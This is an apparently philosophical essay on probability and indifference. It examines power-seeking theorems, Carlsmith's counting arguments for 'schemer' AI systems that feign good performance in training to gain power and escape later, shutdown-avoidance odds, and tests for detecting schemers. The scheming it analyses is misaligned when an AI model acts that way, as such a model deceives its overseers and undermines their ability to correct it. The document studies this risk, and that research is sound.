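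Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns that some definitions make it a tautology that power is valuable. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without spending time, taking risks or giving anything up, then it is worth having, but so are free birthday candles. To predict an agent's behavior, we need to know whether it would pursue power when doing so takes time, involves risk or means giving something up. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help many of us, though few of us find it worth trying to become one.

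Tarsney replies that elementary results can still be informative. If a traveller will accept a 3 per cent risk to gain a little control, we learn more than that control is good when it carries no risk. That is fair, but the 3 per cent figure came from assuming what the places were worth to her. Symmetry alone implies only that some small risk would be acceptable.

The survival example also assumes that an idle survivor gets the same outcomes as a destroyed agent. But an agent might care whether it exists, or might want never to have the option of interfering. Surviving idly and being destroyed would then be different outcomes, and neither position would offer all the outcomes of the other. We could still compare the positions after relabelling, but that would give only the weaker tendency of Proposition 3.

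Tarsney accepts that his results predict less about agents that also care about their own actions. We can't be certain that such an agent will pursue power, since it might dislike power enough to refuse it. But he suggests that these agents might still be more likely, on balance, to choose the more powerful position. If we know nothing about their preferences, an intrinsic dislike of power seems no more likely than an intrinsic attraction to it.

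### Odds that symmetry leaves open

Many pairs of positions aren't ranked by any of the four definitions. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no improved definition could rank them all and still predict what a random agent tends to do.

Suppose an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets it eliminate one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with 1/6.

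An agent that is easy to please might assign a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. The first option lets it eliminate the outcome it dislikes, for an expected utility of 1. The second gives it 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, so it takes the first. An agent that is hard to please might assign 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. The first option gives it 1/3 and the second 1/2, so it takes the second.

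| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 | Eliminate |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 | Raise |

If we are certain that the agent dislikes exactly one of the four outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one it dislikes, our distribution is permutation invariant and the agent takes the first option with probability 1. If we are instead certain that it likes exactly one, and each is equally likely to be the one it likes, our distribution is still permutation invariant, but the agent takes the second option with probability 1. Neither distribution is regular, but we can make them regular by spreading a tiny part of our credence over all other utility functions, which leaves both probabilities as close to 1 as we like.

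So the odds could be almost anything, because they depend on how demanding we expect agents to be, and the symmetry between outcomes doesn't determine that. We could add another symmetry by treating high and low utilities alike. The first option is better when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest together. If all four are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, replacing each utility u with 1 − u reverses this comparison, so each option is best with probability 1/2. But this assumes that agents are as likely to be easy to please as hard to please, which is a further claim about the agents.

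Delays create the same problem even when no choice involves risk. Suppose our robot can either switch itself off at once or enter a corridor and then choose the kitchen or the study. As before, switching off is best if its reward is higher than a weighted average of the corridor's reward and the better room's reward, where the weight on the room is the discount rate, γ. If rewards are independent and uniform, the better room's reward averages 2/3. By the earlier calculation, switching off is then best with probability (3 − γ)/6, which is 10/24 when γ is 0.5.

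Suppose instead that the four rewards are 10, 9, 7 and 0, in an order we know nothing about. At a discount rate of 0.5, switching off is best in all twelve permutations that give it a reward of 10 or 9. It is also best in two of the six that give it 7, namely those in which the corridor's reward is 0. Switching off is therefore best in 14 of the 24 permutations, so it is now more likely than not to be best.

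| Permutation-invariant distribution | Switching off is best (γ = 0.5) | Switching off is best (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, ties broken at random | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 10, 9, 7 and 0 in random order | 0.58 | 0.42 |

This is consistent with the theorem about most permutations, which applies to patient agents, because a robot with a discount rate of 0.5 isn't patient. Turner and colleagues have another result for impatient agents, which requires the routes to match step by step as well as the destinations. The routes here don't match, because the robot can be off immediately but has to cross the corridor to reach a room. If switching off also took one step, in a state with its own reward, we could swap that state with the corridor and "off" with "kitchen". Switching off could then never be optimal under more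 permutations than going to a room, whatever the discount rate.

We may know enough about an agent to narrow the range of possible odds. Turner proves that if two reward distributions never differ by more than some amount in the probability they give to any set of reward functions, they differ by no more than that amount in the probability that an action is best. So if two people's credences about the reward function never differ by more than 0.05, their answers about the robot won't either.

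Two distributions over reward functions can produce almost the same rewards and still give very different probabilities that a particular choice is best. In an example from the thesis, one distribution always gives a state a tiny reward and its neighbour none, and the other always does the reverse. The probability that staying in the first state is best is therefore 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second.

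Tarsney thinks the missing odds matter less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That power is close to ideal for an agent whether it is easy or hard to please, so we don't need to know which kind it is. The two kinds may still differ in how much they would risk for it. Faced with equal chances of the four outcomes, the agent that likes only one of them should accept up to a 3/4 risk of a bad outcome to gain full control, while the agent that dislikes only one should accept no more than 1/4.

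One agent's power also doesn't have to come at the expense of others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. People end up competing for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

Gallow uses a different kind of symmetry. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown to us, and represents those desires by giving a number to each *world*, a complete way that things might turn out. He calls her desires randomly sampled if our credences about them meet three conditions:

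1. The average we expect is the same for every world.
2. For any given world, her satisfaction is as likely to exceed that average by some amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
3. Learning how much she would like some worlds tells us nothing about how much she would like others.

The second condition treats high and low values alike, which permutation invariance doesn't require. It excludes agents we know are hard to please, and the third condition excludes the case where we know Sia likes exactly one world. But Gallow doesn't require every world's value to have the same spread, so his conditions allow some distributions that permutation invariance rules out.

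He also assumes that worlds are detailed enough to include Sia's own choice, so no two actions can lead to the same world, and she may care which action she took. Someone who wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the work even if the result would be the same. The assumption makes Tarsney's inclusion impossible, because no two actions have a lottery in common.

Gallow proves that, for any two one-off actions, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If we reflect all her desires around their average, so that a desire 3 above the average becomes 3 below it, every preference for the first action becomes an equally strong preference for the second. The reflected desires are just as likely as the original ones.

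With three or more actions, treating outcomes symmetrically no longer implies that each action is equally likely to be best. Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose each world's value is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. If an action is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility has the same spread as that world's value. If it could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of their values, which has half the spread. With three actions, a wider spread makes an action more likely to be the best and more likely to be the worst.

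The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses three actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. These figures hold if the first action leads to one world for certain, the second to either of two with equal probability, and the third to any of four. He also proves that with n available actions, each is best with a probability of at least 1/2^(n − 1). With three actions, this minimum is 25 per cent, so none can have a probability above 50 per cent.

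This bias doesn't obviously favour the usual list of convergent means. Gallow suggests that Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she can't foresee what she would then choose. If she is disruptive, her survival may also make the future less predictable.

Sia's second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new ones that will make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires lets her choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to a third. If the three worlds' values have the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow notes that other decisions can favour a change, such as when adopting a new goal is the best way to achieve the old one.

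The third bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, and the values of all five have the same distribution, she waits with probability 4/5. These are the familiar odds of k to 1. But Gallow argues that a bias towards further choices isn't a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six risk of death but gives her the same choice again if she survives.

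Playing leaves more to chance, which counts against it, but it also leads to more choices. Suppose the game has at most two rounds, and each way it could end is a separate world with an independent, normally distributed value. Sia then plays at least once with probability 0.64. So an agent with a strong bias towards keeping its options open can be quite likely to risk its life.

Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that a superintelligence would be catastrophic by default, because a choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

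### Should similar worlds have similar values?

The roulette figure of 0.64 depends on treating the values of "took the safe option at once" and "survived one round, then took it" as independent. That is hard to believe if the two worlds are otherwise alike. Suppose Sia values all the worlds in which she lives equally, and all those in which she dies equally. She then plays only if she prefers death, so the probability that she plays falls to 1/2. More generally, we can object to Gallow's third condition because an agent that values one world highly will probably value very similar worlds highly too.

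The objection also applies to the bias against chance. When one action could lead to any of four worlds, the spread of its expected utility was small because four unrelated values tend to average out. If those values instead have a correlation of 0.9, they tend to rise and fall together, and the spread is 0.96 of a single world's spread instead of half. Applying that correlation within each of the three actions, but not between them, changes the probabilities from 38, 33 and 29 per cent to 33.6, 33.3 and 33.1 per cent, which almost eliminates the bias.

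One could reply that we are judging similarity by our own standards. Gallow warns against projecting human desires onto an alien mind, and worlds that look alike to us might differ in the one respect Sia cares about. The host had this problem with his guest. The northern beach resembled the southern beach in landscape and the southern village in price, and the host didn't know which similarity mattered to his guest.

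This shows that we may not know which worlds are similar for Sia, but it doesn't support treating their values as independent. To do that, we would have to be certain that no feature matters to her across different worlds. The host made the same assumption, so he could learn nothing about southern beaches from his guest's choice in the north.

A better reply gives up independence but keeps the symmetry. Suppose the values of every pair of worlds have the same correlation, because we have no idea which worlds Sia would value alike. As with the robot's states, this doesn't change the odds. If the values are normally distributed, it amounts to adding the same random number to every world's value, which can't affect which action is best. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the probabilities are still 38, 33 and 29 per cent, and Sia plays roulette with probability 0.64.

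The objection therefore works only if similar worlds have similar values and the worlds that might follow one action resemble each other, in respects that matter to the agent, more than they resemble the worlds that might follow other actions. The second condition is plausible for two futures in which Sia is alive and little else differs. It is much less clear for a choice between two large projects that could each turn out in many different ways, and we can't settle whether it holds there by appealing to symmetry between worlds.

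## Counting arguments about the goals of trained AI systems

We know nothing about the desires of Gallow's Sia, but we know that an actual AI system gets whatever goals it has from its training. Some people still predict the result of training with a *counting argument*. They compare the number of possible goals of two kinds and conclude that a system will probably have a goal of the more numerous kind.

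### Number times average weight

Suppose a process picks one option from a long list, and call each option's probability its weight. The probability of a class of options is the sum of its members' weights, which equals the number of members times their average weight. For two classes A and B, therefore,

odds of A against B = (number in A ÷ number in B) × (average weight in A ÷ average weight in B).

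A counting argument supplies the first ratio. The principle of indifference sets the second ratio to 1 by giving every option the same weight.

We can express differences in weight in bits, where each bit of penalty halves an option's weight. Suppose A has 2^20 (about a million) times as many members as B. If each member of A has a 20-bit penalty relative to the members of B, A and B are equally likely.

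| Penalty on each member of A | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| 20 bits | 1 to 1 |
| 30 bits | 1 to 1,024 |

Every row has the same numbers of members, but a ten-bit error in the penalty changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

The formula also explains why the answer depended on the list of options earlier. Listing a ball once for each of its three possible colours triples the number of entries but divides their average weight by three, because the list doesn't affect how someone packed the box. The product of the two ratios therefore stays the same. Someone who uses only the ratio of numbers gets a different answer for each list.

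### The argument for expecting schemers

The best-known counting argument of this kind is about *neural networks*, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. The usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent*, repeatedly takes a few examples, computes a small change to the parameters that would improve the network's performance on those examples, and makes that change.

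In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training might produce *schemers*, AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He compares them to a job candidate who feigns excitement about widgets. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it.

Carlsmith sets out the counting argument with an example in which trainers reward a system for getting gold coins:

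1. A system that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It could value gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these could give it a reason to do well now and gain power later.
3. So more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training.
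4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The counting argument about schemers is better than the cruder argument that most possible goals are bad, which doesn't account for how training selects among goals. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but factories still build cars because they don't arrange parts at random. The argument about schemers allows for some of this selection by counting only systems that do well in training.

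Carlsmith calls the direct step from 3 to 4 the *strict counting argument*, and doesn't rely on it. The step would work if training were equally likely to produce any of the systems counted, or if we knew nothing about which individual systems training favours and gave each the same credence. But training might favour one class over another, either because its members perform better or because of an *inductive bias*, a tendency to reach one solution over another that fits the data equally well.

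In Carlsmith's example, Bob has eaten out in a town with several kinds of restaurant, including ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he picked a restaurant at random, the odds are 10 to 1 that he chose Chinese food over Mexican. But if he prefers Mexican food, he may have chosen it even though fewer restaurants serve it. Since we don't know which cuisine he prefers, we may be tempted to spread our credence over cuisines instead of restaurants.

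The number of restaurants may still matter, because ten restaurants vary more in quality than one. If Bob always goes to his favourite, the odds depend on how correlated his opinions of the restaurants are, as they did with the robot's rooms. The odds are 10 to 1 if his liking for each restaurant is independent of the others, and 1 to 1 if only the cuisine matters to him.

Training may easily overcome even an enormous numerical advantage for schemer-like goals. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of goals still possible. A hundred steps could then cancel the advantage. He understands that training a network with over a trillion parameters might require more than a million steps, so a hundred would be less than a ten-thousandth of the total.

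The steps would have to favour non-schemers, though. If a schemer and a non-schemer gave the same outputs in training and used the same resources, no step would favour either one. Carlsmith suggests that they would use different amounts of resources. A schemer has to work out that doing well now will serve its long-term goal, and watch for chances to escape, which could reduce its performance. But training may be able to give a schemer a simpler goal, because so many goals would lead it to scheme. He guesses that the extra reasoning uses substantially more resources than the simpler goal saves. If he is right, schemers have the lower average weight, but we don't know by how many bits.

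### The looser version

Carlsmith finds what he calls the *hazy counting argument* more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a system to be a schemer and still do well in training, so we should give this possibility substantial credence unless we have a strong reason to expect that training won't produce a schemer. He would take less seriously the possibility that a system does well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise, since that depends on one particular goal.

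He calls the argument unprincipled and informal. He also worries that he finds it persuasive partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

Suppose schemers outnumber non-schemers by 2^20 to 1, and our credence in the unknown penalty on schemers is uniform between 0 and 100 bits. A schemer is then more likely than not only if the penalty is below 20 bits. Averaged over the possible penalties, the probability of a schemer is 0.2. If our credence is instead uniform between 0 and 40 bits, the probability is 0.5.

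The count matters here because a larger count would need a larger penalty to cancel it. But the probability depends just as much on the range of penalties we consider, and we have no better reason to choose 40 bits than 100. We had the same problem when we chose a smallest side for the cube.

Carlsmith's own estimate is about 25 per cent for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has been through standard training on varied, long tasks. He judged it from all the considerations in his report and didn't calculate it from a count.

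A related argument, which Carlsmith attributes to Mark Xu, starts from the number of things a system pursues. A powerful system will pursue many things as means to an end and few for their own sake. So for any given thing, most systems that pursue it probably do so as a means. Most people who want money, for example, want it for something else. But we know that from observing people. Training rewards good performance directly, so it might produce systems that value good performance for its own sake much more often than we would expect from the count.

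### The same argument for overfitting

Critics have replied to both versions with a similar argument that leads to a false conclusion. A network *overfits* if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. So of the functions that fit the training examples, more overfit than generalise. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

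For example, suppose a network has to learn to add two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. It trains on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training pairs is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Only one of these functions gets all the remaining sums right. If all the functions were equally likely, the network would on average get about 5,000 of the remaining sums right, out of nearly 100 million.

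This counting argument uses the uniform prior over functions that makes learning impossible, and real networks don't behave as if they had that prior. As Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) note in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, networks generalise remarkably well even when they have far more parameters than training examples. Classical theory predicts severe overfitting in such networks.

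Networks can represent the bad functions, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain this either. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, whose networks memorised randomly labelled photographs in not much more time than correctly labelled ones. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who used an "attack" data set to vary a standard network's error on new examples from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Overfitting functions vastly outnumber those that generalise well, but their average weight must be so low that ordinary training rarely finds them.

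The comparison shows that we can't generally infer what training will produce from the number of possibilities, but it doesn't show that schemers are improbable. Whatever favours functions that generalise might not favour non-schemers, because a schemer also has to do well on new examples to gain people's trust.

Bob's case shows how much the failure of one counting argument should make us doubt another. Suppose his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we have a credence of 1/2 that he picks a venue at random and 1/2 that he first picks a kind of venue, with each kind equally likely. Our credence that he chose Chinese food over Mexican is then (10/11 + 1/2)/2, or about 0.70. We then learn that he played golf last weekend, although the town has ten cinemas for every golf course. If he chooses restaurants the way he chooses other venues, our credence that he picks at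 random falls to 2/13, and our credence that he chose Chinese food falls to about 0.56.

The golf is a good reason to give less weight to the number of restaurants, but it isn't evidence that Bob avoids Chinese food. Someone who accepts the hazy argument can respond to overfitting in the same way. To conclude that schemers are improbable, we also need evidence that training favours non-schemers in particular.

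### Counting programs instead of functions

Another reply is that the overfitting argument should count programs, or settings of the parameters, instead of functions. Training adjusts parameters, and many settings of the parameters can compute the same function, just as many programs can.

This reverses the result for addition. Suppose every program is 20,000 bits long and an addition rule takes 1,000 bits. A table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits, at about 14.3 bits per answer. If the remaining bits can be anything, 2^19,000 programs contain the rule and 2^5,800 contain the table, so the odds are 2^13,200 to 1 in favour of the rule. A program could also use the rule for the training pairs and give nonsense for the others, but it would need extra bits to distinguish the training pairs from the rest, and each extra bit would halve the number of such programs.

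If we count schemers in this way, the odds of getting one don't depend only on how many goals a schemer could have. Suppose a schemer and a non-schemer share most of their program. The schemer needs m extra bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour in training. Its goal can be anything, so the bits that describe the goal can take any value. The non-schemer doesn't need that reasoning, but it needs b bits to specify one particular goal. The odds in favour of a schemer are then 2^(b − m) to 1.

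The number of possible goals no longer appears in the formula, because allowing longer descriptions adds goals but leaves fewer programs for each. If b is 30, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of a schemer when m is 20, and 1,024 to 1 against when m is 40.

One of Carlsmith's points suggests that b may be small. Any capable system needs concepts such as honesty, human values and reward, whatever its goal. A non-schemer's program can therefore specify its goal by referring to a concept the system already has, instead of describing the goal from scratch.

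But nobody knows b or m for a real network. Supporters of this way of counting accept that we don't understand networks' parameters well enough to do the count. Critics add that networks differ so much from idealised programs that conclusions about one may not apply to the other.

### What explains a system's goals

The critics also use Huemer's rule that we should apply indifference only to whatever explains the rest. They think saying that a system has a goal just summarises its behaviour. If so, the goal doesn't explain the behaviour, and we shouldn't start with equal credence in every goal. They suspect that counting arguments assume a separate "goal slot", in which we could replace paperclips with staples without changing the rest of the system. Carlsmith himself allows that a system's goals might be a tangle of rules of thumb, patterns of attention and impulses that can't be neatly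 separated from its abilities.

Goals do seem to explain behaviour sometimes. If a traveller buys a ticket to the coast because she wants to go there, her goal explains the purchase. A goal could similarly explain the behaviour of an AI system that represents an outcome and plans how to reach it.

Yet even if a system's goal explains its behaviour, the goal itself depends on the network's starting parameters, the training examples and the way each training step changes the parameters. Under Huemer's rule, we would therefore assign probabilities to those first, so the rule doesn't support counting goals on either view. Developers usually draw the starting parameters at random from a distribution they choose, and we can study what random parameters produce.

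### Drawing the parameters at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a small network. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 artificial neurons, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. They checked that the network can compute almost all of these functions, then drew up to ten billion sets of parameters and counted how often each function came up.

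Some functions came up so often in the ten billion draws that the researchers could rank them by frequency. If all the functions were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly not have produced the same one twice. The function with rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent. The million most common have a combined probability of about 16 per cent, although they make up less than one in 10^32 of the functions.

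All the common functions were simple by a measure called *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which is low when a list of outputs is made up of repeated patterns. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution had little effect. The researchers estimate that the functions' probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. But ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion, so most of that range comes from assuming that the formula also holds for rarer functions.

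They also tested a larger, four-layer network of a type often used for images. They drew parameters for it and recorded how it labelled a thousand photographs from CIFAR10, a standard collection of labelled images. The probability of each set of labels was again closely related to the set's complexity.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies the same probabilities and relates them to entropy. A function from seven bits to one has low entropy if it gives the same output for nearly every input. Only 128 functions give a 1 for exactly one input, whereas about 2.4 × 10^37 give a 1 for exactly half of them. If every function were equally likely, we would almost never see one of the 128. A bias towards low entropy makes each of them much more likely.

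A result by Dingle and colleagues helps explain why the common functions are simple. It applies when a fairly simple rule turns random inputs into outputs, as a network's design turns random parameters into functions. The probability of an output is then at most 2^(−aK + b), where K approximates the length of the output's shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the rule (this b is unrelated to the schemers' b). If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves this limit. The result shows that if networks are biased, the bias is towards simplicity, but it doesn't show that they are biased.

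However, some simple functions are unlikely to appear. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) shows that random deep networks tend to produce simple functions whose output stays the same even when the input changes a lot. A function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1 doesn't fit this pattern. It is easy to describe, but changing any single input changes its output.

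Valle Pérez and colleagues apply their results to training by assuming that stochastic gradient descent is about equally likely to reach any setting of the parameters that fits all the examples. Under this assumption, the probability that training produces a given function is roughly the probability that random parameters would produce it, given that they fit the examples.

They call this assumption informal but give some support for it. Networks also generalise well under other training methods, and in the studies they cite, stochastic gradient descent differs from the simple version by at most a few per cent. This suggests that most of the bias comes from the network, not the training method.

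### From functions to goals

These experiments help explain why the overfitting argument fails. Simple functions are rare, but each has a very large weight. But the experiments don't provide weights for goals. A function from seven bits to one doesn't have a goal, and in a larger system, a schemer and a non-schemer could give identical outputs for every training example.

To compare the two classes, we would need to know the total weight of all the parameter settings that produce schemers, and we could measure that only if we could recognise a schemer. We also couldn't find a schemer by drawing parameters at random. If random parameters produced a capable system with probability 2^−1,000, no sample we could ever take would be likely to contain one.

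Critics of the counting argument have suggested that networks' bias towards simplicity makes schemers less likely. Networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. But trained networks can learn to respond to small differences, as when the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. A schemer also pursues the same goal throughout, so we could describe it as either a system that suddenly changes its behaviour or one that never changes its goal. We can't tell from the experiments which description matters for the bias.

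Counting possible final systems leaves out the path that training takes, which may also affect a system's goals. Carlsmith suggests that a system might acquire a schemer-like goal by chance and keep it because it leads to good performance, or that turning the system into a schemer might be the easiest way to improve its performance once it understands its situation. But gradient descent works in small steps, so it might not be able to turn a non-schemer into a schemer unless each step improved performance. And before the system understands its situation, training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead it to give up reward.

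### Values an agent was never likely to have

Thorstad raises a similar problem for the power theorems. Suppose an agent prefers to shut down, but most permutations of its reward function don't favour shutting down. He denies it follows that the agent could easily have had one of those other reward functions and so is lucky, though he thinks this is the most natural interpretation.

Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these values swapped would rob her. But Thorstad thinks it implausible that he could easily have been that person, even with different parents, genes and upbringing.

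Giving him more crimes to choose from hardly raises the chance that he commits one. Suppose he could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. Eighteen of the twenty-four permutations now favour a crime, so the share has risen from 1/2 to 3/4, but the average weight of those permutations in our formula is tiny.

The example is convincing because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent could also learn morality well enough to conclude reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. It wouldn't need a perfect capacity for moral learning or perfect training data. Someone who worries about schemers could reply that a system might learn what people value without coming to value it too. Counting permutations can't settle this disagreement, because the theorems don't model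 how an agent learns its values.

Some critics go further and hold that counting arguments provide almost no evidence about whether training will produce schemers. This criticism mainly concerns systems trained to predict text and then lightly trained further on human feedback. Carlsmith's 25 per cent estimate is for goal-directed systems trained on long, varied tasks. One can therefore accept the criticism and still worry about such systems, but must then base that worry on what their training rewards.

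### Looking at what training produces

Researchers have sometimes seen what goal a system seems to have learned. Thorstad describes an agent that Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys, and it ignored the chests to do so in places with many keys. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. It learned to chop them down as fast as possible, which led to deforestation when it operated in other places.

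Both agents kept doing what had worked in training, and nobody could have predicted either result by counting the goals that fit that training. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen, but he notes that these systems were very simple and expects fewer mistakes from capable systems trained in many environments.

As evidence that language models understand morality, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving tumours to every living human to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about the model's goals, because a schemer would have given the same answer. A test can help us identify schemers only if their chance of passing differs from that of other systems.

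Researchers can deliberately build schemers to measure how well a test detects them. Suppose a test catches 60 per cent of schemers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other systems. Someone who initially gives a 25 per cent probability that a new system is a schemer should raise it to 91 per cent if the test flags the system, and lower it to 12 per cent if it doesn't.

If passes were independent, sixteen would be enough to cancel odds of 2^20 to 1 in favour of a schemer. But a schemer that avoids detection once will probably avoid it again, so repeating the same test provides much less evidence than independent passes would. The 60 per cent figure also applies to schemers that researchers built on purpose, and schemers that emerged from ordinary training might be harder to catch.

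## Ranges of probability and unforeseeable consequences

The casino inspector and the tourist had the same credence in heads, although only the inspector knew the chance. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that we shouldn't represent ignorance with a single *probability function*, which assigns one probability to every claim. One alternative is to believe every uncertain claim to the same degree and give up the rules of probability. The better-known alternative is to use a set of probability functions.

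### Ignorance under every description

Norton thinks a completely ignorant host would believe "coast or mountains" exactly as strongly as "coast". One of his arguments is that ignorance should stay the same when we redescribe the possibilities. If the host merges the coast and the mountains into "countryside", he still knows nothing, so he believes "countryside" and "city" to the same degree. He already believed "coast" and "city" to the same degree, so he must believe "countryside" as strongly as "coast".

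Norton gives another argument for anyone who thinks the list of three places is better than the list of two. It swaps claims with their negations. Suppose we are waiting for a coded message about an invasion, which may come by land, by sea, by both or by neither. Message 6 means "by sea" in one code book and "not by sea" in the other. If we are completely ignorant, learning that we had the wrong book shouldn't change how strongly we believe message 6. So we should believe "by sea" and "not by sea" to the same degree, and the same is true of any other claim in the book that isn't settled by logic.

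No probability function can satisfy this requirement, because the function would have to give probability 1/2 to each of "by both", "by land only", "by sea only" and "by neither". Exactly one of these is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

Norton replaces the rules of probability with a weaker requirement, that we can't believe a claim less than another claim that implies it. "By both" implies "by sea", so we believe "by sea" at least as much as "by both". "Not by sea" implies "not by both", so we believe "not by both" at least as much as "not by sea". But we believe each claim as much as its negation, so we must believe all four equally. Norton extends this reasoning to every claim that could be true or false.

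Unknown quantities cause a similar problem. Suppose we know only that x is between 0 and 1. We could describe it instead by y = 1 − x, or by z = 1 − √(2x − x²). Both also lie between 0 and 1, and applying either formula twice returns x. Norton thinks our beliefs about x, y and z should therefore be the same. But x is below 0.2 exactly when y is above 0.8, and also exactly when z is above 0.4. So the probability that x is above 0.8 must equal the probability that it is above 0.4, and the probability that it is between 0.4 and 0.8 must be 0. The same argument with values other than 0.2 gives every other part of the range probability 0.

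Norton's argument is strongest against anyone who, like Jaynes, derives probabilities from symmetry, because it shows that enough ignorance produces more symmetries than a probability function can have. But it isn't obvious that swapping a claim with its negation should leave our beliefs the same. "By both" is true in only one of the four cases and its negation, "not by both", is true in the other three, but Norton doesn't count this as a reason to believe the negation more strongly. Someone who does can deny that the swap should leave our beliefs the same, but then has to explain why those four cases are the right ones to count.

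Norton's state of ignorance also makes learning hard. He accepts that it is hard to update in the usual way, although he thinks it suits reasoning about some indeterministic physical systems.

### A set of probability functions

The philosopher James Joyce thinks we can represent ignorance without giving up probability. On his view, a person should keep every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude. If some of these functions give a claim a probability of 0.2, others 0.7, and the rest something in between, the person's credence is the range from 0.2 to 0.7. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga quotes the claim that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". He also quotes Isaac Levi, who held that a precise judgement can be unwarranted and arbitrary even for someone who has thought clearly about the evidence.

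*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) describes a problem by Daniel Ellsberg that shows what a range of probabilities can represent. An urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The principle of indifference gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so a ticket that pays $100 for red is worth the same as one that pays $100 for black. A ticket that pays $100 for "red or yellow" is also worth the same as one for "black or yellow".

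Yet many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability function supports both preferences, because the first requires black to have a probability below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. A range of probabilities can describe the difference between these bets. The probability of red is exactly 1/3 and that of "black or yellow" exactly 2/3, while the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. These preferences show that many people treat known and unknown chances differently, though they don't prove that doing so is rational.

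Two outcomes can also have the same range of probabilities even when one is definitely at least as probable as the other. If the host keeps every probability function, the probabilities of "coast" and "coast or mountains" both range from 0 to 1, but each function makes "coast or mountains" at least as probable as "coast". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* therefore warns that the range alone doesn't fully represent a person's beliefs.

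Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, therefore proposes imprecise credences as an answer to Norton. Norton had already objected that each function in the set still obeys the rules of probability. If a function gives each of the three places 1/3, swapping every claim with its negation gives each place 2/3, which breaks those rules. The swap therefore changes the set of functions even if it leaves the ranges of probability the same. But the host may accept this, since he needs probabilities to compare bookings.

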